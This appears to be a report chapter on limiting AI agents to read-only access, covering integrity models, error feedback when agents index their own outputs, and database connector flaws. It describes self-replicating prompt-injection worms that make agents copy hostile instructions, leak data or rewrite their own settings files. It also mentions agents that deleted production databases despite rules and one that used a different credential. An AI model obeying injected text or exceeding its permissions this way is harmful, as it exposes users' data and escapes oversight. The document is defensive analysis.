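The fourth premise is based on the fact that agents need only read access to search, open and quote documents, not on a count of tasks. The best available count of agents' tools seems at first to contradict the premise.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers. A language model sorted them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which change something outside the agent). Human reviewers agreed with 81% of the labels they checked. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. If users increasingly want agents to act, an agent that can only read may soon be of little use to them.

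The figure is indirect because Stein estimated use from downloads. Download data existed for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and each installation counted as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with one search tool and three editing tools therefore added one perception use and three action uses, even if the agent only searched. By number of tools rather than estimated use, 50.6% were for perception and 36.0% for action.

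The sample also underrepresents office assistants. Software development and other IT tools accounted for about 90% of server downloads, and the growth came largely from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The count typically excludes the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots, which many companies would use to search their own files. So the trend is good evidence that developers are installing more tools that can act, but it doesn't show much about how often someone who asks a question needs a document changed.

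About 58% of the servers in Stein's data (11,174) had at least one action tool. A company that installs a server to search its files may well get editing tools too, so there is reason to check what comes with a search tool.

Employees also make mistakes. IT Brew cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans in which accidental deletion accounted for 33.9% of reported data losses, more than device damage or malware. Companies still let employees write to document stores, and b is large for them because their jobs include writing policies and answering tickets. The case against giving the help assistant write access therefore doesn't depend on it being more careless than employees.

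### Reading first and writing afterwards

Some agents need write access, for instance to keep a handbook up to date. Two security models from the 1970s suggest how to limit what an agent may change based on what it has read.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed their model to protect military secrets. In it, every program and document has a confidentiality level. A program may read documents at or below its own level and write only to documents at or above it. The restriction on writing stops a program from reading a secret file and copying the contents into a public one. Under this rule, a help assistant cleared to read the salary files may not edit a wiki page that the intern can open. Write access can therefore expose confidential text as well as damage documents.

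Kenneth Biba reversed the idea to protect integrity, which here means how far people can trust a document. In his strict version, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. That would prevent the assistant from reading supplier emails, which it needs. Biba's low-water-mark rule is more practical. It lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. If i(s) is the program's integrity level and i(o) the document's, then:

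- after reading o, the program's new level is min(i(s), i(o));
- the program may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

Suppose the company assigns level 3 to its policy handbook, level 2 to employees' notes and level 1 to supplier emails. The assistant starts the session at level 3.

| Step | Assistant's level afterwards | Can it edit the handbook? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the session | 3 | Yes |
| Reads the returns policy in the handbook | min(3, 3) = 3 | Yes |
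| Reads a supplier's email | min(3, 1) = 1 | No, because 3 > 1 |
| Reads the returns policy again | min(1, 3) = 1 | No |

The rule applies whether or not anyone detects a prompt injection. A harmless email lowers the assistant's level as much as a hostile one, and rereading the policy doesn't raise it again. The assistant can still write to a level 1 document, such as a scratch file that nobody treats as official.

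The protection depends on correct labels. If the company gives level 3 to everything in the policy folder, the assistant can still edit the handbook after reading a forged policy in that folder. A new session may start at level 3 only if the assistant carries nothing over from the old one, because a saved summary of a supplier's email is no more trustworthy than the email.

The rule also hampers an agent that searches widely. One search might return nine policies and one supplier email, and the assistant then loses the right to edit the handbook even if the email is irrelevant. Biba's rule now lets it write only to documents that the company trusts no more than that email. If the assistant is also cleared for the salary files, Bell and LaPadula's model lets it write only where the contents are at least as confidential as salaries. Hardly any document in the company would meet both conditions,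 so the assistant would have close to read-only access.

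## Stores that an agent both reads and writes

A harmful write does more damage if the agent later searches the store it wrote to, because the error can affect its later answers. The help assistant has this problem when its application saves answers as tickets. Monday's ticket incorrectly lists 90 days for Maria to return the laptops instead of the supplier's 60, and the intern's search returns that ticket on Tuesday.

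Let Dₜ be the set of searchable documents when question qₜ arrives, and R(qₜ, Dₜ) the passages that the search returns. The model writes the answer yₜ = G(qₜ, R(qₜ, Dₜ)). If the application saves and indexes it, then

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ {yₜ}

and the next search covers one more document, which the assistant wrote. If the answer never enters the index, Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ and a mistake in yₜ cannot reach later searches.

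Monday's ticket may even rank above the supplier's email, since it repeats Maria's question, which is much like the intern's. If the assistant relies on the ticket, the application saves a second ticket that gives 90 days. The next employee's search then returns two tickets that agree and one email that contradicts them. The tickets look like independent confirmation, although both result from the same mistake.

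Saving answers also spares the assistant from repeating work, such as the six searches it might have needed to find the right limit. Whether an agent gains or loses from reading its own output depends on how many of its records are wrong and how closely it follows them.

### Agents that reuse their own records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rules for saving records by giving three agents long series of tasks, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Each record pairs a past task with what the agent did, and the agent retrieves the records of similar tasks as examples. The first agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It did 2,392 tasks and retrieved four saved records for each. The second plans the path of a car (2,000 tasks, one record each), and the third identifies attacks from network traffic (1,200 tasks, three records each). All three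 used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The agents started with 100 or 180 records. Under the first rule they saved no new results, and under the second they saved all of them. Under the third, they saved only the results that a language model approved. The strictest rule, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, admitted only results that matched the correct answer or, for the driving agent, came close enough to the correct path.

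| Rule for saving | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are the shares of tasks the agent got right. Saving everything was the worst rule for all three agents, although for the network agent the difference was only about three tasks in 1,200. The strictest rule was best for all three and more than doubled the health-record agent's accuracy compared with saving nothing. So an agent can benefit from writing to its own store if something reliable checks each record first.

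Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to a tendency they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Whether this helps or hurts the agent depends on whether the stored output is right.

Saving everything could also have failed for another reason, such as too many irrelevant records. To check, the researchers tested a version of the driving agent that retrieved the same records for each task, but with the correct path in each record instead of the agent's own. Under every rule that added records, the agent at first did worse with its own paths than with the correct ones. The gap grew over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the language model's judgement. Under the strictest rule, the gap shrank, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own paths. Since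 both versions retrieved the same records, the growing gap is good evidence that errors in the records, and not just their number, held the agent back.

A store full of errors does harm even without a feedback loop. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting records and didn't let it save new ones, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

Deleting bad records afterwards helped only if the results were judged reliably. One rule removed a record if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the results were poor on average. When results were checked against the correct answers, this rule raised the health-record agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model judged the results, the rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The researchers attribute this drop to the language model misjudging some results and deleting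 useful records.

These records are worked examples, whereas a help assistant mostly retrieves facts, which it may copy more or less readily than examples. The agents also ran on a model that is weak by current standards. The researchers repeated parts of the driving test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but did not include the rule of saving everything, so it is unclear how much a stronger model's own unchecked records would reduce its performance.

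### Errors that return in new records

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes propagation, in which a stored error changes what the agent does later, from reproduction, in which the error appears again in a newly written record. When Monday's ticket leads the assistant to tell the intern "90 days", the error has propagated. If a program then has the model condense the month's tickets into a list of common answers, and the list says that laptops can be returned within 90 days, the error has also reproduced. Deleting Monday's ticket won't remove the error from the list, and the intern's ticket is still there for the model to condense again next month.

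The researchers tested agents on household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and elementary science tasks, with three openly available models. That gave nine combinations. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and the researchers then measured its success on separate tasks while its memory stayed frozen. They compared four kinds of memory:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
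|---|---|
| Raw records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries that the model inferred from past attempts | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Raw records only, with temporary guidance that the model writes for a task when useful | 59.9% |

The paper's title is somewhat too strong, because a plain agent without memory averaged only about 41%. All four kinds of memory helped on average, but adding the model's own rules to the raw records made the agent worse in seven of the nine combinations.

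A more direct test used the best design and compared discarding the guidance after the task with storing it for reuse. Storing it lowered success in all four combinations tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence against saving what a model infers. It doesn't prove that errors carried over from one task to the next, since the guidance could have been correct for one task but unsuitable for another.

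To check whether harmful rules lead to more harmful rules, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then traced which later rules the model had derived from attempts made with a flagged rule in context. In most of the six settings, these later rules were more likely than others to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. The researchers call this finding descriptive rather than causal. An agent may retrieve some rules mainly for hard tasks, and those rules would look harmful even if they were sound. The researchers also don't report the number of rules in each group, so the 55-point gap may be based on only a few.

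In another test, the researchers gave an agent deliberately wrong rules. It completed 20% of 30 tasks, compared with 23% with no rules and 40% with correct ones. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task, so the test is only weak evidence that wrong rules hurt, though it clearly shows that correct rules help.

Filtering the rules had mixed results on the shopping tasks, where a stronger model, GPT-5.5, checked new rules before the agent stored them. Success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for the agent that kept only rules. But it fell from 56.0% to 44.0% for the agent that normally discarded its guidance when the researchers gave it the approved rules.

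The best design closely resembles a form of document search. A company keeps its policies and emails searchable and has the assistant write a summary when somebody asks, but leaves the summary out of the index. Wang and colleagues' agent, however, still saved a record of each attempt, including any mistake that the temporary guidance had caused. A help assistant that saves nothing also avoids feeding such mistakes back into later answers.

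### When errors multiply

Neither study measured how often an agent copies a false statement from company documents, but a simple model with assumed numbers can show when such errors die out and when they take over.

Let x be the share of searchable documents that are wrong, at first 1%. The assistant writes notes, and each note draws on k = 5 documents picked at random. A note has an e = 1% chance of containing a fresh error. If at least one of its sources is wrong, it also has a chance c of copying the error. At least one of k sources is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ, so the share of new notes that are wrong is

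w(x) = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − c[1 − (1 − x)ᵏ])

At the start, 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% of notes have at least one wrong source. If c is 50%, about 2.5% of notes copy an error, and new errors bring the share of wrong notes to about 3.4%. Adding these notes to the index raises x, so later notes are wrong slightly more often. The table shows this for a store that starts with 10,000 documents.

| Copying chance c | c × k | First notes wrong | Whole store wrong after 10,000 notes | After 90,000 notes | In the long run |
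|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 22% | 49% |

The product ck makes the difference. While x is small, 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ is close to kx, which gives

w(x) ≈ e + ckx

One extra percentage point of wrong documents therefore adds about ck points of wrong notes. If ck is 0.5, the extra point adds half a point, which later adds a quarter, and so on, until the share of wrong documents settles near e/(1 − ck) = 2%. If ck is 2.5, each point adds two and a half more, so the errors multiply. Growth slows only when many notes have several wrong sources, because a note counts as wrong only once in the model, however many errors it copies. When the share reaches 49%, about 96% of notes have at least one wrong source, and half of those copy an error.

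The long-run figures apply only when notes far outnumber the original documents. An assistant that saves 1,000 answers a day would write 90,000 in three months, while one that saves ten a day would take almost 25 years to write that many.

A company could try to keep ck low by retrieving fewer documents. With k = 1 and c = 50%, the product is 0.5. But a model that sees only one source can't detect that another contradicts it, so c may well rise as k falls. Having reviewers check notes before indexing is a more dependable way to lower the product. If they remove a share d of the wrong notes, it becomes about ck(1 − d). At ck = 2.5, they have to catch more than 60% of the wrong notes to keep errors from multiplying. This is consistent with the large difference between the strict and lenient judges in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

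Real searches don't pick documents at random. If saved answers rank above the originals because they resemble the questions, errors can spread faster than the model predicts. They spread more slowly if the index ranks official policies first or if employees correct old notes.

If the notes never enter the index, x stays at 1%. With c at 50%, the ten-thousandth note has the same 3.4% chance of being wrong as the first. The assistant still misleads some employees, but its errors don't make later answers worse. The company can keep the notes for people to read, as long as the assistant can't search them and nobody pastes them into documents it can search.

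### Instructions that copy themselves

In the model above, the assistant copies errors by accident, but an attacker can also write text that gets a language model to copy it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with email assistants in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They called the attack Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet.

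The attack uses three things that an email assistant does in normal operation:

1. It stores each incoming email in the database that it searches.
2. When its user writes or answers an email, it retrieves related emails and gives them to the model.
3. It puts the model's text into an email, which goes to another person.

The attacker only has to send one email. It contains some ordinary text, which helps the search find it, and a prompt injection. The injection contains instructions for the model to copy the injection into its output and do something harmful, such as adding private details from other emails. If the recipient's assistant later retrieves the email and the model follows the instructions, the next outgoing message contains the private details and a copy of the injection. The next recipient's assistant stores that message, and the cycle repeats without the attacker doing anything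 more. The private details go to whomever the user was writing to, so the attacker may never see them.

Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on an assistant they had built, mostly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used public Enron emails to make mailboxes for 20 employees, each with 50 received emails, 50 sent emails and the hostile one. The assistant wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded drafts and answered messages, 1,000 times each. When it retrieved 20 emails per task, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and leaking worked about 20% of the time for replies and expanded drafts. It worked less often for new emails because searching with a short subject line rarely retrieved the hostile email.

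The mailboxes were so small that a search returning 20 of 100 emails would include a randomly chosen one about a fifth of the time. A real mailbox may hold tens of thousands of emails, so the hostile email would have to match the topic much better to be found. Its harmless opening text also strongly affected whether the search found it. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it found an email that opened with a description of Enron 77% of the time, but one that opened with general praise only 20% of the time.

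A second test measured how well the instructions survived repeated copying along chains of 20 employees. The researchers made sure that the assistant retrieved them at every step. Through the eleventh step, the model copied the instructions and leaked data more than 90% of the time. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed near 100% throughout, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell to 64%. But when the instructions asked for email addresses, between 26% and 37% of the addresses in the output did not appear in the emails that the model had read.

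The revised version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), renames the attack RAGworm and reports that each infected assistant infects 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one success in five emails, that would take about 100 emails to different people, so the figure seems to describe a busy mailbox. The measurements in both versions are now mainly of historical interest, because the models of 2024 followed injected instructions more readily than the best current ones do. The three steps are still common in email assistants.

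### Detecting the copies

An instruction that copies itself has to appear in both the model's input and its output, so Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares the outgoing text with each email the model has read. It uses three standard measures of overlapping words and phrases, and a small statistical model classifies the overlap as suspicious or not. If it is suspicious, the assistant warns the user before the text is sent. On emails similar to its training data, the detector caught every hostile copy and raised a false alarm for 1.5% of ordinary emails.

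The detector was less accurate on a different collection, the emails that the US State Department released from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. There, the probability that it gave a random hostile message a higher score than a random harmless one was between 79% and 97%, depending on which overlap measures it used. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could ask the model to reword the instructions each time, which would reduce the overlap.

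Cohen and colleagues also suggest storing fewer emails, for example only those from known senders or those the user has answered. This keeps many hostile emails out of the search, but the assistant can't find a genuine first message from a new supplier. Someone who reads each draft before sending it could also notice the leaked details, which are visible even if the attacker hides the instructions.

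### Agents that rewrite their own settings

Later work has moved from an assistant that researchers built to software that people use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can run programs, edit files, and exchange messages with people and other agents. It loads its instructions from text files at the start of each session, and it can edit those files.

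The attack gets an agent to add instructions to its own settings file. The agent loads this file at every start, so unlike an email in Morris II, the file doesn't have to match a question to be retrieved. After loading the instructions, the agent carries out a harmful command and passes them on in shared chats.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials on isolated copies of OpenClaw with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the command after a restart and passed the instructions on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks through a malicious add-on package succeeded most often, at 82%. The test did not include models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, some of which are much harder to attack with injected instructions.

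Some agents refused the harmful command but still passed the instructions on. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instructions in 65% of trials, passed them on in 55% and carried out the command in 48%. A filter that blocks only harmful commands would therefore not stop some agents from spreading the attack.

In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times, and no agent removed the instructions from the settings file. The researchers also followed chains of up to five agents. The chains averaged 4.8 steps when the instructions were passed on in an add-on package. When a model had to rewrite the instructions for each new agent, the wording gradually weakened and the average fell to 3.0.

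Zhang and colleagues estimate spread by multiplying the number of agents an infected agent contacts per round by the share it infects, a product like ck in the model of copied errors. With five contacts and a 40% success rate, each infected agent infects two others per round. An outbreak can grow whenever this number is above one. The success rate comes from their trials, but the five contacts are an assumption. Their projection for all 40,000 installations therefore shows what could happen in a densely connected network and isn't a forecast.

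When a system has several kinds of agents, analyzing each kind separately can hide a growing attack. Suppose each infected email or ticket assistant infects, on average, 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.6 of the other kind. Each infected agent then infects 1.1 others in total, so the attack grows, even though it would die out within either kind alone. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through an illustrative example of this type in which the combined figure is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside contacts and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381.

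All the spreading in these studies took place in laboratories. Matsuoka warns against reporting such demonstrations as real incidents. He reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case of the full scenario he analyses, in which hidden instructions reach many agents and later trigger coordinated destruction.

### The link that a read-only store cuts

In Morris II, four things have to happen before a hostile email produces another one. Read-only access prevents only the last.

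| Link | In the email assistant | Does read-only access prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text enters the index | The application indexes incoming mail | No, because ingestion uses its own credential |
| The search finds it | The assistant looks for related emails | No, because searching needs only read access |
| The model copies it into its output | The model follows the injected instruction | No, because the credential doesn't affect what the model writes |
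| The output enters a store that an agent searches | The email arrives in another indexed mailbox | Yes, if the agent cannot write to any such store and no other process saves its output there |

The last row requires more than a read-only token for Maria's mailbox. Sending an email creates a document in the recipient's mailbox, so an assistant that can only read her mailbox can still spread the instructions to her colleagues if it has a tool for sending email. Its access to their mailboxes is read-only only if it has no such tool. If the assistant writes drafts for Maria to send, she can stop the instructions from spreading, provided she reads the drafts.

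AgentWorm depends on write access at an earlier point, because the agent must change its own settings file for the instructions to survive a restart. Making that file read-only for the agent should break the cycle. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach, stopped the attack completely, but that hardly any of the public configurations they examined used such controls. An agent that needs to remember things between sessions still needs a protected place to write them.

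The supplier mailbox is the remaining way for outsiders to add text to the help assistant's index, because ingestion still indexes whatever they send. If 500 hostile emails arrive in a year, all 500 may end up in the index, and any of them could mislead Maria. But if the assistant's answers never enter a searchable store, the assistant cannot add thousands more entries that repeat what those emails say.

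## Read-only connectors and where the limit is enforced

A request to edit a document passes from the model through the client and the connector to the store, and a company can block it at any of these points. Measures closest to the model take the least effort, but they work only if the model behaves well or some program identifies the request as a write. If the store refuses all writes from the assistant's credential, the block doesn't depend on identifying the request's purpose.

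### Instructions to the model

The weakest way to limit an agent to reading is an instruction in its prompt. *Best practices for AI agents*, which the database host Tiger Data wrote for its customers, suggests telling a coding agent which database is live and instructing it to treat that database as read-only. It also suggests telling the agent to show the user any command that does more than retrieve data before running it. Tiger Data claims only that such instructions reduce mistakes, and it also recommends stricter measures.

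Only the model enforces an instruction not to write, so a write can succeed if the model overlooks the instruction, misreads it, or follows other text. The agents that deleted the PocketOS and Replit databases both had written rules. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) reports a milder case from a support assistant at a Romanian government agency. Staff sometimes ask it for a current detail, such as a company's tax number, and the model was prone to answering with a value from an old ticket. Prompt instructions were an unreliable fix, so the application now uses fixed rules to recognise such questions and answers them without the model. The assistant runs on small models, and larger ones follow instructions more reliably.

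### Labels on tools

An MCP server can attach four true-or-false labels, called annotations, to each tool it offers. The protocol specifies a default for any label the server leaves out.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change its environment | False | Run the tool without asking the user |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
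| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | True | Check the results for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and connects to outside systems. If the help assistant's search tool has readOnlyHint set to true, the client can run searches without asking Maria first. If a developer adds a second tool and forgets the labels, a client that follows the defaults asks her before each call.

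The labels come from the server, and the client can't check them. A server could label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. According to Model Context Protocol, developers raised this problem when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label that it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, thought that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls every annotation a hint. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

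A false read-only label is worse than no label, because it may cause a client to skip the approval prompt that a cautiously designed client would otherwise show Maria before the tool runs. The tool can then write without her knowledge. This can happen even when the server's developer is honest, because a tool the developer believes is read-only may have a flaw that lets it write.

Model Context Protocol distinguishes a hint from a contract. A hint helps a client make a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on the hint being true, the authorization system or the environment that runs the tool has to guarantee it. A company that writes its own MCP server has good reason to trust its hints, but they still don't block anything by themselves.

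### Leaving out the write tools

The model can only call tools that the client offers it. If the help assistant has only tools for searching and opening documents, it has no direct way to request a deletion. Either the client or the server can shorten the list of tools. It is safer for the server to do this and also refuse calls to the missing tools, because a tool hidden only by the client is still available to any other program that uses the same connection.

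Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* lists 15 tools. Nine read files, metadata, permissions or earlier versions. Five have write access, and they create, copy, update and trash files and upload new versions. The last requests access to a file, which changes the permissions only if somebody grants the request. Anyone with a paid Claude plan (Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise) can add this server as a connector, so a Claude user who only wants to search a drive may also get a tool that moves files to the trash. Google's test prompt for the server asks for a summary of a marketing plan and uses only two of the tools, one to find the file and one to read it.

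In March 2026, about 17% of users had enabled the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which gives agents access to code repositories, according to Model Context Protocol. Many people connect an agent to GitHub so that it can change code, so the other 83% were not necessarily careless. Still, the low figure suggests that a company can't count on its employees to find and select such a mode. Employees couldn't get the same effect from the annotations either, because no MCP client at the time let users filter tools by them.

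A short tool list does not keep an agent read-only if the agent has another route to the store, such as a shell or a tool from another server. Users often combine tools from several servers in one session. The list also fails if a remaining tool can do more than its name suggests. A document search tool usually takes a few words, and the connector builds the request to the store around them. Database tools often accept a whole command written by the model, because nobody can predict which tables a question will involve. If a tool runs any command the model writes, the agent could use it to delete everything in the store, even if it has no other tools.

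### Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL

When the model writes the command, a safeguard has to prevent changes to the data. Most databases take commands in SQL, a language in which SELECT retrieves rows and other commands insert, change or delete them. Anthropic published a small MCP server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, as a reference for other developers. An agent could use the server to list tables and run queries, and it was supposed to permit only reads.

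The server relied on a feature of PostgreSQL, the read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of commands that a database treats as a unit. PostgreSQL refuses to change data while a read-only transaction is open. For each query, the server did the following:

1. It took an open database connection from a shared pool.
2. It started a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the model's text to the database.
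4. It returned the resulting rows to the agent.
5. It cancelled the transaction and put the connection back in the pool.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a server that ran each query in a read-only PostgreSQL transaction and then cancelled the transaction. If a query contained only a command to delete tables, PostgreSQL refused it. But the server accepted several commands in one query, so a query could end the read-only transaction and then change data. When the server tried to cancel the transaction, it had already ended, and PostgreSQL returned only a warning. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user asks the agent to run such a query and presents it as preparation for a database migration. An instruction hidden in a retrieved document could ask for the same thing.

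The repaired server sends the text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single command. It also closes the connection after every query instead of returning it to the pool.

Datadog recommends connecting through a restricted database account in any case. If the account has no permission to change tables, an attacker who ends the transaction still can't change them. The account alone would not have stopped one call from affecting another, because calls could share a connection, and a setting changed by one call stayed in place for the next unless the connection was idle for ten seconds. Datadog demonstrated this by setting the query time limit to one millisecond, which made longer queries on that connection fail, even those from other users. This counts as a write under the working definition of read-only, even though no document changed, because the setting affects what other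 people can find. Closing the connection after each query removes the setting.

The flaw was in the first release, on November 19, 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. A Datadog engineer found it independently and reported it with a patch on April 1, 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fix on April 9, the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project on May 29, but did not release the fix in the packages that developers install. In August 2025, one of those packages still had about 21,000 downloads a week. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads, but anyone who installed the server that way got the flawed version.

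### Other checks that missed writes

Developers of other database servers tried to recognise writes by examining the text of the command. Their checks have failed in several ways.

Some read-only connectors checked only the beginning of a query. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a server made by ExecuteAutomation whose read tool accepted any text that began with SELECT. That text could include a second command of another kind, and even a single SELECT could call a function that disconnects another user. Akamai found the same kind of check in a server for Pinot, an analytics database. If that server was reachable from outside, people could query the database without logging in.

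Other developers listed the commands they wanted to forbid. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, describes a tool in ProxySQL, a program that passes queries on to MySQL databases. Although the tool was named as read-only, it checked the text against a weak list of forbidden terms and then ran the original text on a connection that accepted several commands in one request. A write could therefore follow a harmless query.

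In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported two flaws in its PostgreSQL server that undermined the read-only restriction. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), published on September 4, reports that the server's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete. An attacker who got a suitable text into the material that a user's agent processed might have changed data despite the restriction. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published on September 9, reports that a similar text could run programs on the computer that hosted the database, even with the server in its default read-only mode. The attack used an export command, which sounds like a read but can pass its output to a program. It worked only on databases that customers ran themselves, and only if the connector's account had unrestricted "superuser" rights or specific permission to run programs on the host. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws.

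Some checks examined more of the command but still missed part of it. AWS's server for DocumentDB, a document database, accepted queries made up of several stages. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) explains that read-only mode failed to block two types of stage that save their results in the database. In AWS's MySQL server, a command could get past the check if it had comments inside it, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026). Postgres MCP Pro, an independent server for PostgreSQL, parsed each query and checked the names of functions. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that it did not check functions in the part of the query that specifies where the data come from. This gap let attackers read files on the database's computer rather than write data, but it shows that even a check that parses the query can be incomplete.

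These reports don't show how often anyone exploited the flaws, and AWS's bulletins mention no victims. They also don't show what share of all database servers have such flaws. They do show that developers at large and small organisations have made similar mistakes, and a bit of notation explains why the mistakes are so hard to avoid. Let W be the set of requests that would change the store, B the set that the connector's check blocks, and A the set that the credential permits. The writes that get through are

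(W ∩ A) \ B

that is, the requests that are writes, that the credential permits, and that the check doesn't block. If the credential permits everything, the developer has to make B cover all of W, including obscure commands and any that a later version of the database adds. If the credential permits no writes, W ∩ A is empty, and a gap in B lets nothing through. AWS accepts this conclusion for its MySQL server. It calls read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says that the effective boundary is the permissions of the database user.

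A connector's check is still a useful addition. It can reject a mistaken command early and tell the agent why, and it may catch a write if an administrator has accidentally given the account too many permissions.

### Scopes in Google's connectors

For a shared drive or a mailbox, the credential is usually a token with a scope. Google describes three scopes for files in Drive:

| Scope | What it permits | Google's sensitivity class |
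|---|---|---|
| drive.readonly | Seeing and downloading all of the user's files | Restricted |
| drive.file | Seeing, editing, creating and deleting only the files that the user uses with this app | Non-sensitive |
| drive | Seeing, editing, creating and deleting all of the user's files | Restricted |

Google's sensitivity classes don't indicate which scopes allow writing. Google puts drive.readonly in the same class as full access, presumably because an app that can read every file could also leak every file. An administrator who chose the scope in the least sensitive class would pick drive.file. The help assistant would then be unable to search most of the 10,000 documents, but it could delete the few that Maria had used with it.

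For its Drive server, Google tells administrators to add both drive.readonly and drive.file. The agent can then read everything its user can read, but change only files the user has used with the app, such as those the app created. If a colleague of Maria's wrote the returns policy and she has never used it with the assistant, the assistant should be unable to edit it. This combination suits an agent that writes reports and saves them in the drive. The help assistant only answers questions, so an administrator can leave out drive.file. With drive.readonly alone, Drive should reject the five write operations even if the tools remain on the list.

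Google lists broader scopes for Docs, Sheets and Slides, including both read-only and editing scopes, so an administrator who pastes in the whole list loses the protection that drive.file gave. If the returns policy is a Google Doc that Maria may edit, an agent with her token could now edit it through the Docs server. The list for Calendar contains only read scopes, although the same page says that agents can schedule meetings. Administrators need to compare each scope with what the agent has to do, because a general description of the connector can overstate or understate what its scopes allow.

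Google's servers also require the user's approval before certain sensitive actions, such as putting a file in the trash. Google advises turning off the client's own confirmation prompts for these servers so that users don't have to approve the same action twice. With those prompts off, approval depends entirely on Google's server.

A token's scope limits every request made with it, including requests the agent sends through a shell instead of the connector. The limit fails if the administrator chose too broad a scope, if a user later approves a broader one, or if the agent finds a different credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

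### Permissions in the store itself

A company can also limit the account behind the token. If the help assistant has its own drive account that can only view files, the assistant can't edit them even with a token that has the full "drive" scope, because a token can't grant rights that the account lacks.

In a database, the account is called a role, and an administrator grants it individual privileges. AWS recommends a separate role for the MCP server with three privileges: connecting to the database, using the relevant schema (a named group of tables), and running SELECT on its tables. It advises against connecting as an administrator. An administrator's role can read stored credentials, disconnect other users and bypass row-level security, the rules that set which rows each user may see. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a leak that depends on a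 role that can bypass row-level security.

AWS also recommends making all of the role's transactions read-only. This is useful, but withholding write privileges matters more, because a role without them can't grant them to itself. PostgreSQL lets an administrator or a session make read-only transactions the default, but according to its documentation, an individual transaction can override a session's default. A role with write privileges can therefore override the default with one command and write.

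Tiger Data offers a stricter version of the default that a session can't override. An administrator can apply it to all databases or only to those tagged as production, but the second option leaves a production database unprotected if someone forgot to tag it. Forgetting a step is safer with Tiger Data's read-only roles. A new role can log in but has no privileges on any table, so the database rejects every query until an administrator grants SELECT. If the administrator forgets, searches fail and somebody will soon notice, whereas an agent's unnecessary privilege might go unnoticed for years.

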